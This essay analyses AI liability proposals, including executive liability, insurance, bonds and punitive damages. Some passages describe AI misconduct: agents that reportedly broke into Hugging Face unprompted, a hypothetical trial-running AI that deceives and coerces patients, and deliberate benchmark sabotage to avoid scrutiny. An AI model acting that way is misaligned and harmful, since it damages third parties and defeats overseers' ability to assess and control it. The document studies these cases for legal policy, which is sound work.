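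The clause seems too broad because it voids any contract that requires a person other than a frontier developer to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the act. Liability insurers agree to do this, so a court that read the clause literally could void the developer's insurance. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the Institute's summary describes the clause as protection for customers and other downstream companies. A legislature should make an exception for insurers. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act avoids the problem by voiding only promises made by members of the value chain.

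### Released weights

A developer can fix a model it hosts or cut off a dangerous customer. If it has released the weights, it can do neither for the copies that other people hold. Under the ARCH Act's five-year clause, it would still be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes that those copies cause. If a developer released weights at the start of 2028, the clause would cover harm until the end of 2032. Since victims have six years to sue after discovering an injury, someone could sue almost eleven years after the release.

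Open-weight developers can object that joint and several liability would make them pay for the actions of strangers. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* says that economists generally prefer this rule when one party can monitor and control the others, as a main contractor can with subcontractors. When the parties act independently, it may be better for each to pay only its own share. A developer that sells access online is somewhat like the main contractor, but a developer that has released its model's weights has lost most of that control.

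Before the release, though, the developer could have tested how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, or withheld the most dangerous versions. Liability gives it a reason to do so, but also discourages some useful releases. Arnold suggested offering a safe harbor or limiting strict liability to the largest developers. He also warned that penalizing companies only when someone steals their weights would encourage them to publish the weights to avoid the penalty.

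The ARCH Act's exemptions make the open-weight developer's position worse. If a startup strips the safeguards from a released model, victims can sue the original developer under the act but not the startup, and the developer can't recover damages from the startup under the act either. The exemptions protect small companies from ruinous claims, but in this case they protect the company that made the model more dangerous.

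### Liability across the whole value chain

Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, victims could sue that startup. They could also sue the online clinic whose model chose fatal doses for 60 patients, if the model was defective. The clinic might have to pay all the damages and then seek contribution from the developer. A court would divide the damages by considering causation, whose decisions contributed to the defect, and who had access to information about the model's risks. The developer would therefore probably owe most of the damages, but if it were bankrupt, the clinic would have to cover whatever the developer couldn't pay.

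That is hard to reconcile with the Institute's complaint that developers push liability onto smaller companies that can't test the models. The bill defines deployers to include people who use a model for their own purposes, so an ordinary customer could in theory owe the full damages.

The wording may limit this danger. Companies and users are jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A small deployer could argue that it therefore owes only its own share, which would turn the rule into several liability. Legislators could settle the question by keeping joint and several liability for developers and making small deployers and users liable only for their own shares.

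### Making rivals pay

Both model bills hold companies liable only if they contributed to the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, even if they had nothing to do with the model. In the $50 billion example, they would pay the missing $10 billion. Three developers whose risk scores gave them shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would owe $5 billion, $3 billion and $2 billion.

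Friedman expects this to make rivals watch one another. They might share tools for controlling AI systems, agree on outside audits, or set up a joint insurance fund that charges riskier members more. At present, a company that invents a good safety tool has little reason to give it to competitors. Under Friedman's scheme, sharing the tool would make the company less likely to have to pay for a competitor's accident.

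The incentive could be weak. If the $50 billion disaster had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the company with the 50% share would pay $5 million a year on average. Halving the risk would save it $2.5 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The incentive would be stronger if the likely shortfall were larger, as long as the other companies could still pay.

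Careful companies would object to paying for careless ones. Friedman answers that safer companies would owe less, but the measures of risk he suggests include compute, the number of parameters and AI revenue, which mostly reflect size. A large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one, and might be able to reduce its share only by shrinking. A score that included audit results would reward care more directly, if the auditors were reliable.

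Another concern is that companies may take more risks if their rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman would therefore normally make rivals pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. He considers exceptions for a company whose collapse would itself be dangerous, for example because a less careful rival might buy its technology. In such cases, the rivals' payments could be loans to the company.

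Friedman modeled the scheme on state guaranty funds, through which American insurers help pay the customers of insurers that fail. The record of these funds is mixed. Mayers, Lee and Smith, in *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*, found that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after states created the funds, though the increase was significant only for insurers owned by shareholders. Bohn and Hall, in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, found that more than a third of failed insurers had increased their premium income by over 50% in the two years before they failed. But *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem* found that life insurers' portfolios had less overall stock market risk in states where taxpayers did not pay for failures, which fits Friedman's idea that companies monitor each other when their own money is at stake.

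The bad results from guaranty funds may not carry over fully to AI. A guaranty fund gives customers less reason to avoid a shaky insurer, which makes it easier for that insurer to grow. The victims of an AI catastrophe may never have chosen the developer, so promising to compensate them would remove less pressure on it to be careful. But insurance regulators can inspect companies' accounts, and Bohn and Hall found less abuse where regulators had more resources. AI companies, by contrast, keep secret much of the information a rival would need to monitor them. According to Lawfare, details of training data and safety tests are often proprietary or known only to insiders.

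Sharing that information could help the companies collude. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) lists agreements to restrict output, divide markets or share information as possible antitrust problems. For example, an agreement to delay dangerous models might also protect the companies' profits from existing ones. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A Senate bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about frontier AI risks has been before the Judiciary Committee since July 2026 (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Congress could let companies share safety tools and test results but not agree on prices, and could require a regulator to approve any agreement to delay a release.

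## Personal liability for executives and directors

When a company owes damages, the company pays them. Under limited liability, its shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Its executives and directors don't owe the company's debts just because they run it. If an AI developer went bankrupt owing $50 billion, its chief executive could normally keep their house, savings and past bonuses.

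But the law has never protected people from liability for their own wrongs. If a chief executive orders engineers to switch off a safety monitor that she knows a hospital relies on, and a patient dies, the family can sue her as well as the company. Courts generally ask whether the executive took part in the wrong. An executive who merely cut the safety budget, or never asked to see the test results, is much less likely to be held liable to victims. Proposals for personal liability would affect these executives most.

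### Why a company's liability may not reach its managers

Suppose the chief executive in the $50 billion example gets a yearly bonus of 1% of profits. The $20 million precaution would cost her $200,000 a year. In a disaster she would lose her job and, say, $10 million in future pay, but the precaution lowers the yearly chance of that by only 1 in 2,000, which is worth $5,000 a year to her. She does better by skipping it, even though it would save the company an average of $25 million a year in damages if the company were strictly liable and able to pay. A founder with a large shareholding would bear more of the company's loss.

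Having to pay damages personally might not change her mind. If victims could also take her $100 million fortune, the precaution would be worth $55,000 a year to her, still far less than the lost bonus. The threat of prison after a disaster would change it only if she dreaded prison as much as losing another $290 million.

A penalty works much better when officials can impose it before a disaster. If skipping a precaution were itself an offense, with a 1-in-10 chance of detection each year and a punishment as bad for the executive as losing $10 million, she would be risking an average of $1 million a year to save $200,000.

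### What the AI proposals say about individuals

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a liability regime that is otherwise strict, but it would hold executives and board members personally liable only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the most egregious cases. This exception makes sense, because strict personal liability would ruin careful executives over accidents they couldn't have prevented, and their money would hardly help the victims of a $50 billion disaster.

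The chief executive with the bonus would probably avoid personal liability. The precaution prevents only slightly more harm than it costs, so skipping it is hard to call gross negligence. She would be more likely to be held liable if she had refused a $200,000 fix after her engineers warned her in writing.

Aguirre's safe harbors might also protect executives. Liability for a qualifying system returns to what "people and companies" normally face, so the special rule for executives would presumably lapse. A legislature should deny this protection to anyone who obtained a safe harbor with a safety case they knew was false.

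Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, people could go to prison even if no one was hurt. According to thezvi's summary of Section 15, the felonies include training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying in an application, fraudulently promising safety precautions and ignoring an emergency order. All carry sentences of 10 to 25 years. The misdemeanors, which carry six months to a year, include using or improving a frontier model without a permit and deliberately lowering a benchmark score to avoid scrutiny.

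thezvi noticed a bad incentive here. Someone who never applies for a permit commits a misdemeanor, while someone who applies, is refused and goes ahead commits a felony, so an executive determined to train a model would do better not to ask. thezvi would also make benchmark sabotage a felony, but found the long sentences acceptable because the felonies mostly require knowledge or open defiance. That requirement protects a chief executive whose staff misled her. It also means that the engineer who started a forbidden training run may be the easiest person to convict.

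The ARCH Act has no separate rule for executives, but its definition of a developer might include some of them. A parent company that controls a frontier developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" counts as a developer, and so does any other person who controls one that way. The Future of Life Institute's text excludes individual board members only if they lack that authority.

A chief executive who decides when to release a model seems to fit the act's language about control. In statutes, "person" usually covers both people and companies, and the act would have little reason to exclude individual board members if individuals could never count. But lawyers often use this language for parent companies and subsidiaries, and the act's own exemptions use it that way. A court might also want a clearer statement before making someone personally liable for $50 billion.

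If the definition does cover her, she would face harsher liability than anything Aguirre proposes. She would be strictly liable, jointly and severally with the company, even for a catastrophe that no amount of care could have prevented. A director could avoid this liability by staying out of decisions about testing and release, when a safety law should encourage her to take part in them. Legislators could fix both problems by limiting the definition to companies and writing a separate, fault-based rule for individuals.

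### The Senate hearing of September 30, 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on September 30 about attacks by AI agents. Senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Support was far from unanimous, and Roll Call reported that Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed competition with China.

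Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but Altman declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

Ohm told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, the reports would read something like a criminal indictment with a confession. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not fit the case well. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not be considering a charge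 under the current law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on cybersecurity and AI, disagreed. He told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this, and that after several incidents, a further incident would be at least "knowing". This probably stretches the word, because knowing that agents sometimes break into other systems is different from knowing that one is doing so now. Still, running the next test without better containment may well be reckless. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison in Tucker's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026): the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked is responsible even if they never meant it to hurt anyone.

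The day after the hearing, Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the existing hacking law to cover hacking by AI agents. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face the same liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

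Murphy said that executives could go to jail, and in the title of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he told developers to prioritize safety "or Face Prison Time". But a company can't go to prison, and the prison terms that 葉 lists apply to operators and developers, so prosecutors would still have to show that a particular executive was an operator or developer, or took part in the offense. "Should have known" is also the standard for ordinary negligence, which rarely sends anyone to prison. Legislators could keep that standard for damages and require recklessness for jail.

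Ohm's own proposals focused more on compensation. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyber incidents. The next proposals in Congress also focused on companies. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act draft came out a week after the hearing, on the same day as a framework for catastrophic AI risks from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

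### Rules that already reach executives

American food and drug law can convict an executive who did not know about a violation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the general manager of a small drug company that had shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. *United States v. Park* (1975) extended this liability to the head of a large company. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and inspectors kept finding rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said that he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation but had not used it. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

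Under this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives have little to gain from ignorance. The punishments are usually light, such as the $250 fine Park paid. But prison is possible. Two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg each received three months after a 2010 salmonella outbreak that may have sickened tens of thousands of people, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Legislators can reasonably allow either very long sentences or convictions without proof of knowledge, but not both, so the 10 to 25 years in the Center's bill would be hard to justify under this doctrine.

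The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its financial reports. Someone who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the violation was willful. An AI law could require the same for a safety case. AI executives already sign safety promises. Roll Call reported that several signed a White House commitment the day before the Senate hearing, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". A certification rule would add criminal liability for executives who knowingly certify a false safety case.

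Knowledge can still be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. All five chief financial officers who had served under him pleaded guilty to crimes related to the fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires each firm to write down in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A botched computer migration at the bank TSB in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank properly managed the risks of its main technology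 supplier. An AI developer could name one executive responsible for containing models during tests and another responsible for securing the weights.

The rules differ most when an executive did not know about a violation. For example, staff might train a model beyond the compute limit in its permit, and the chief executive might never open the weekly reports that show the overrun.

| Rule | Would the chief executive face punishment? |
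|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Probably not unless the model caused harm, and then only if ignoring the reports was grossly negligent |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Not for the felony, which requires knowledge; possibly for a misdemeanor if she was reckless |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Probably, since she had the power to stop the run |
| Certification, as in Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if she signed a statement that she knew was false |
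| Senior Managers Regime | Probably a fine or a ban, because reading the reports was a reasonable step |

### Whether personal liability changes behavior

The best historical evidence comes from 19th-century banks. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England bankers between 1867 and 1880. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law passed, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts to lose. Banks whose managers married after the law passed borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The extra protection did not lead to more investment in the surrounding counties. These findings may not carry over to AI, however, because bank failures were fairly common. An AI executive might ignore a 1-in-1,000 risk of failure, even though a banker would never have ignored a 1-in-10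 risk.

Evidence on Sarbanes-Oxley is more mixed. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounts less after the act but more often changed real business decisions to reach profit targets, for example by cutting research. AI executives might likewise avoid whatever a certificate covers and take the same risk in another form. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, because the act changed many other things and followed scandals that had frightened executives anyway.

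In a 2020 evaluation by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the senior managers rules had improved behavior in the industry. Regulated firms have reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, so this is weaker evidence than the New England study.

### When the company pays anyway

Companies often promise to cover their executives' legal costs and damages. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows this for claims by outsiders if the executive acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was not against the company's interests. Delaware courts distinguish gross negligence from bad faith, so a company might be able to pay for an executive who was liable under Aguirre's gross negligence rule, but it would have much more trouble paying for willful misconduct. If a company did pay a $100 million judgment for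 its chief executive, shareholders would bear the loss, and liability would no longer be much of a threat to her.

Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company can't. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude deliberate crimes, as well as injuries and property damage, which companies normally insure separately. An executive sued over deaths caused by a model might therefore have less cover than one sued by shareholders.

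The ARCH Act bans indemnifying frontier developers, but the ban doesn't cover promises that developers make themselves. If a chief executive counts as a developer, her insurance could be void, while the company's promise to indemnify her would remain valid because the company is also a developer. That promise would be worthless if a catastrophe bankrupted the company.

Britain's financial regulator forbids firms to insure anyone against its fines. An AI law could do the same. It could still allow insurance for damages, since victims benefit from that money, but require executives to pay a fixed share of the damages themselves. Companies could respond by raising salaries, but executives would still keep more of their salary by preventing the accident. The strongest argument for criminal penalties is probably that nobody can serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf.

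### Overcaution, silence and scapegoats

Executives may become too cautious if they face prison for a bad release but get only a small part of the benefits of a good one. In *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) found that American companies took fewer risks after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than British and Canadian ones did. Some extra caution is the purpose of the rule for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it is harder to defend for a useful medical model with well-understood risks. A gross negligence standard leaves executives plenty of room for honest mistakes, and legislators can limit personal liability to the highest tiers.

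A more serious problem is that executives may try not to learn bad news. If a felony requires knowledge, a lawyer may advise the safety team not to write memos about problems and the chief executive not to read them. The corporate officer doctrine reduces the benefit of ignorance, but staff who fear prosecution may still hide mistakes from their bosses. A partial answer comes from aviation, where American pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies could have similar protection for prompt reports of accidents, with the heaviest penalties for concealment. British regulators have also punished an attempt to silence people, fining Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

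Prosecutors may also pursue whoever is easiest to reach. After Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions tests, American judges sentenced an engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. Prosecutors also charged the former chief executive, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Assigning responsibilities in advance, as British banks must, makes it harder for a company to choose whom to blame afterwards. But the company can still assign a risky responsibility to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. An AI law should therefore require the executive responsible for safety to have the authority to stop a training run or a release.

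## Damages larger than a company can pay

A court can't make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose the developer facing a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of $50 billion in harm is strictly liable and owns $10 billion. In a disaster it would lose the $10 billion, and the victims would bear the other $40 billion. The $20 million precaution lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 2,000, so it saves the developer an average of only $5 million a year in damages. The developer skips it, although it would prevent an average of $25 million a year in harm.

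### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call such a developer judgment-proof because it can't pay all the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that such companies take too little care and take on activities they should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million, for example, might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. Without the precaution, the AI developer would pay an average of $10 million a year in damages, even though its model does an average of $50 million of harm. It therefore gains from releasing the model if the model is worth more than $10 million a year to it.

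Shavell also found that the problem is milder under negligence. A careful developer owes nothing under that rule, so taking the precaution removes all of its expected damages instead of half. The table assumes that courts judge care accurately.

| What the developer owns | Yearly damages saved by the precaution under negligence | Yearly damages saved under strict liability | Does it pay $20 million for the precaution? |
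|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | No |
| $30 billion | $30 million | $15 million | Only under negligence |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | Yes |

This is a problem for tier schemes because the $30 billion developer would stop taking the precaution if a legislature moved its model from a negligence tier to a strict liability tier.

Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence does when care costs money, as it usually does for AI companies. The company might have lost that money in a disaster anyway, so care is effectively cheaper. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. With a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing everything, a $20 million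 precaution is effectively only $10,000 cheaper.

### Rich developers and larger disasters

The leading developers own far more than $10 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of trading that day, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). A company that rich would take the precaution if it expected to owe the full $50 billion.

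However, market value is what investors will pay for a company's future profits, and a disaster could destroy much of it. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. BP survived and eventually paid around $65 billion, but it still had oil fields all over the world. An AI company's most valuable asset may be the model that caused the disaster, and officials could order it off the market.

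The judgment-proof problem, then, mainly concerns smaller companies in a $50 billion disaster, including those that adapt other companies' released models, but a large enough disaster would extend it to every company. The host of AXRP valued a death at $10 million, a figure American regulators use, though Weil said courts tend to award less. At that value, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, and even a developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay less than a fifth of that. Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

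Some disasters would leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the case, so the risk of human extinction adds nothing to a developer's expected damages under either negligence or strict liability. Weil groups such disasters with those whose damages would be too large to pay and calls all of them "practically non-compensable". Since a top tier exists for the models most likely to cause these disasters, liability leaves out the largest share of the risk in that tier.

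### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for these disasters before they happen. When a model causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, its developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining, and several become ill and sue. The developer was lucky to discover the problem through a limited harm, since it couldn't have known that the deception would stop there.

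In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the harm that victims could not collect for, multiplied by its probability.
- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total harm the developer should have expected to cause and be able to pay for.
- EP measures how far preventing this kind of injury would also prevent a catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.
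- EA is the average of the same measure over all the injuries the developer can pay for.

Suppose the $10 billion developer's model injures two groups of patients every year. It deceives some into joining a trial and gives others wrong doses because of arithmetic errors, and each group loses $4 million. Victims of the possible $50 billion disaster would be unable to collect $40 billion of their losses, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that disaster makes N $40 million. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent the disaster (EP is 1), while preventing arithmetic errors would do little (EP is 0.2). The average, EA, is 0.6. The deceived patients would receive $40 million × 1/2 × 1/0.6, or about $33.3 million, in punitive damages, and the patients given wrong doses would receive about $6.7 million.

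The precaution would now be worth its $20 million cost, because it halves N, which saves $20 million a year in punitive damages on top of the $5 million in ordinary damages. A developer that fixed only the arithmetic would still owe the full $40 million in punitive damages, all of it to the deceived patients.

The result depends on how often near misses happen. If these injuries occurred in only one year out of ten, CT would be $800,000 instead of $8 million, because CT is an expected amount. The punitive damages would total $400 million in a year with injuries, which still averages $40 million a year. Weil suggests that, in practice, juries could measure the harm the system actually did. That would be easier, but the developer would pay $40 million only once in ten years and would go back to skipping the precaution. If near misses were as rare as the disaster itself, the formula would produce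 an award of $40 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. In his LawAI commentary, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning.

N can also be enormous. If eight billion lives are worth $10 million each, a 1-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, and an award of that size for a single near miss would bankrupt the $10 billion developer. A tenfold disagreement about the probability changes the award tenfold. Weil would have specialists estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model could take it and whether it would. Adding up the results gives a minimum, since the specialists may have missed some routes. The jury would have to consider what a reasonable developer would have believed at the time of training or release, ignoring anything learned later. Weil said on AXRP that individual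 juries could get the number wrong without causing much harm, as long as they didn't consistently err in one direction.

American law would need to change first. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and let courts, for the first time, base punitive damages on injuries that never happened. But it could not override the constitutional limit in *State Farm v. Campbell*, where the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The deceived patients' $33.3 million is about eight times their losses, but it would be about 83 times their losses if near misses happened once in ten years.

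### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would let victims collect more than the developer owns, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. At a fair price, $50 billion of cover would cost the careless developer $50 million a year, and $40 million of that would pay for losses victims would otherwise bear. Legislators would therefore have to require insurance. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a new agency could make it a condition of a permit, and thezvi reports that the agency would also score applicants on their plans for obtaining it. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act doesn't require developers to have insurance, a bond or a minimum amount of assets, even though it applies only to catastrophes.

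Insurance makes a developer more careful if the insurer can see how careful it is. With a full $50 billion policy, the precaution would cut the fair premium from $50 million a year to $25 million, so the developer would take it. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had taken it, the premium would stay the same and the developer would save nothing. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets. An insurer could probably check whether a developer had secured its model's weights or isolated its tests from the internet, but it would struggle to check whether training had given the model unintended goals.

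One drawback of a minimum asset rule is that it excludes companies that can pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. Shavell finds that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm. In the AI example, a strictly liable developer with slightly more than $40 billion in assets would already take the precaution, but a minimum that high would still limit frontier development to a few very rich companies.

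On AXRP in 2024, Weil said existing insurance policies topped out at around $10 billion. Even with a policy of that size and an insurer that checked its precautions, the $10 billion developer would save only $10 million a year by spending $20 million. It would need more than $30 billion of cover for the spending to be worthwhile. Weil would encourage insurers to test how much cover they can sell. A developer that could show it had $100 billion of cover would face punitive damages only for the risk of harms larger than that.

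Insurers have so far offered AI developers much less. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.6% of $50 billion, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. In November it reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from the data company Verisk. Startups such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell special AI cover, mostly to businesses that use AI and in amounts of tens of millions of dollars.

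A law that required $30 billion of insurance today would therefore probably stop the $10 billion developer from operating. Insurers would in effect decide who could release a frontier model, and they might refuse to insure a fairly safe one just because they had no past accidents to base a price on.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

A bond is money, or a guarantee from a bank or insurer, that a company provides in advance and that the state can claim if the company fails to meet its obligations. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas began to require bonds from all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. Before then, many small producers could pay a modest fee instead, and some went bankrupt and left the state to plug their wells.

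About 6% of producers left the market as soon as the requirement applied to them, and these tended to have worse environmental records. Larger companies took over most of their wells. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut oil production by around 5% on average. Producers also abandoned fewer wells and broke fewer rules that protect groundwater.

The Texas bonds were small, generally between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells a company had. A bond for AI developers might therefore help even if it were far smaller than the worst possible harm, because it would exclude companies that no guarantor trusted. It would probably also leave the industry with fewer, larger companies. But the Texas guarantors knew roughly how much it cost to plug a well and how often producers failed to do it, and nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. A modest bond would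 also barely change the incentives of a company that already has billions of dollars at stake.

### Moving the danger into a small company

A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof by handing dangerous work to a company with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for signs of this in American industries that exposed workers to different amounts of dangerous substances. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

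American states made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste at different times. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared these laws with records of toxic spills from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Small manufacturers were more closely associated with spills in states with strict liability, which fits the idea that larger companies had passed risky work to them. The study can't show directly who passed work to whom, but it suggests that strict liability led to less extra care than intended.

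An AI company could similarly train a model and let a subsidiary with little money release it. The subsidiary would find it harder to do the training, because it couldn't afford the chips unless its parent paid for them. Diseases from dangerous substances also take decades to appear, and a small company may have closed by then, whereas a cyberattack by an AI agent does its damage within days. A tier scheme could still encourage this use of subsidiaries if liability jumped at the top tier.

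Legislators can make a parent company liable for damages its subsidiary can't pay. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parents liable for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Some lower courts already followed a similar rule, so the decision gave new protection only to parents in other parts of the country. Subsidiaries of the newly protected parents increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% compared with other subsidiaries, mostly because they invested less in pollution control rather than because they produced more.

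The ARCH Act may repeat the problem, because its test of day-to-day authority resembles the one in *Bestfoods*, which normally made a parent liable only if it had taken part in running the polluting plant. An AI developer's parent could take the profits and set the budget but leave daily decisions to the developer. A legislature could prevent this by making any company that owns most of a frontier developer liable for the damages the developer can't pay. Even then, a parent might give less attention to a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening than to toxic emissions, which happen every year.

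### The nuclear scheme

American nuclear power combines several of these remedies. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because it believed that companies wouldn't build reactors if they faced unlimited liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describe how the scheme works for large reactors:

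1. The company gets a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.
2. It accepts all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. After a severe release of radiation, it also gives up most of its legal defenses.
3. It buys the most liability insurance available, currently $500 million per site. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.
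4. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay in installments of no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise the total available to about $16.3 billion.
5. The industry owes nothing above that amount. Congress would decide whether to provide more, and the law doesn't say where the money would come from.

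The pool has never had to pay. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer of cover. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

The scheme is better at paying victims than at deterring accidents. If one reactor caused $10 billion of damage, insurance would cover the first $500 million, and owners would contribute $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. If the responsible owner had only one reactor, it would pay 1% of the damage. It would also lose the reactor, but most of the pressure to run it safely has to come from licensing and inspections.

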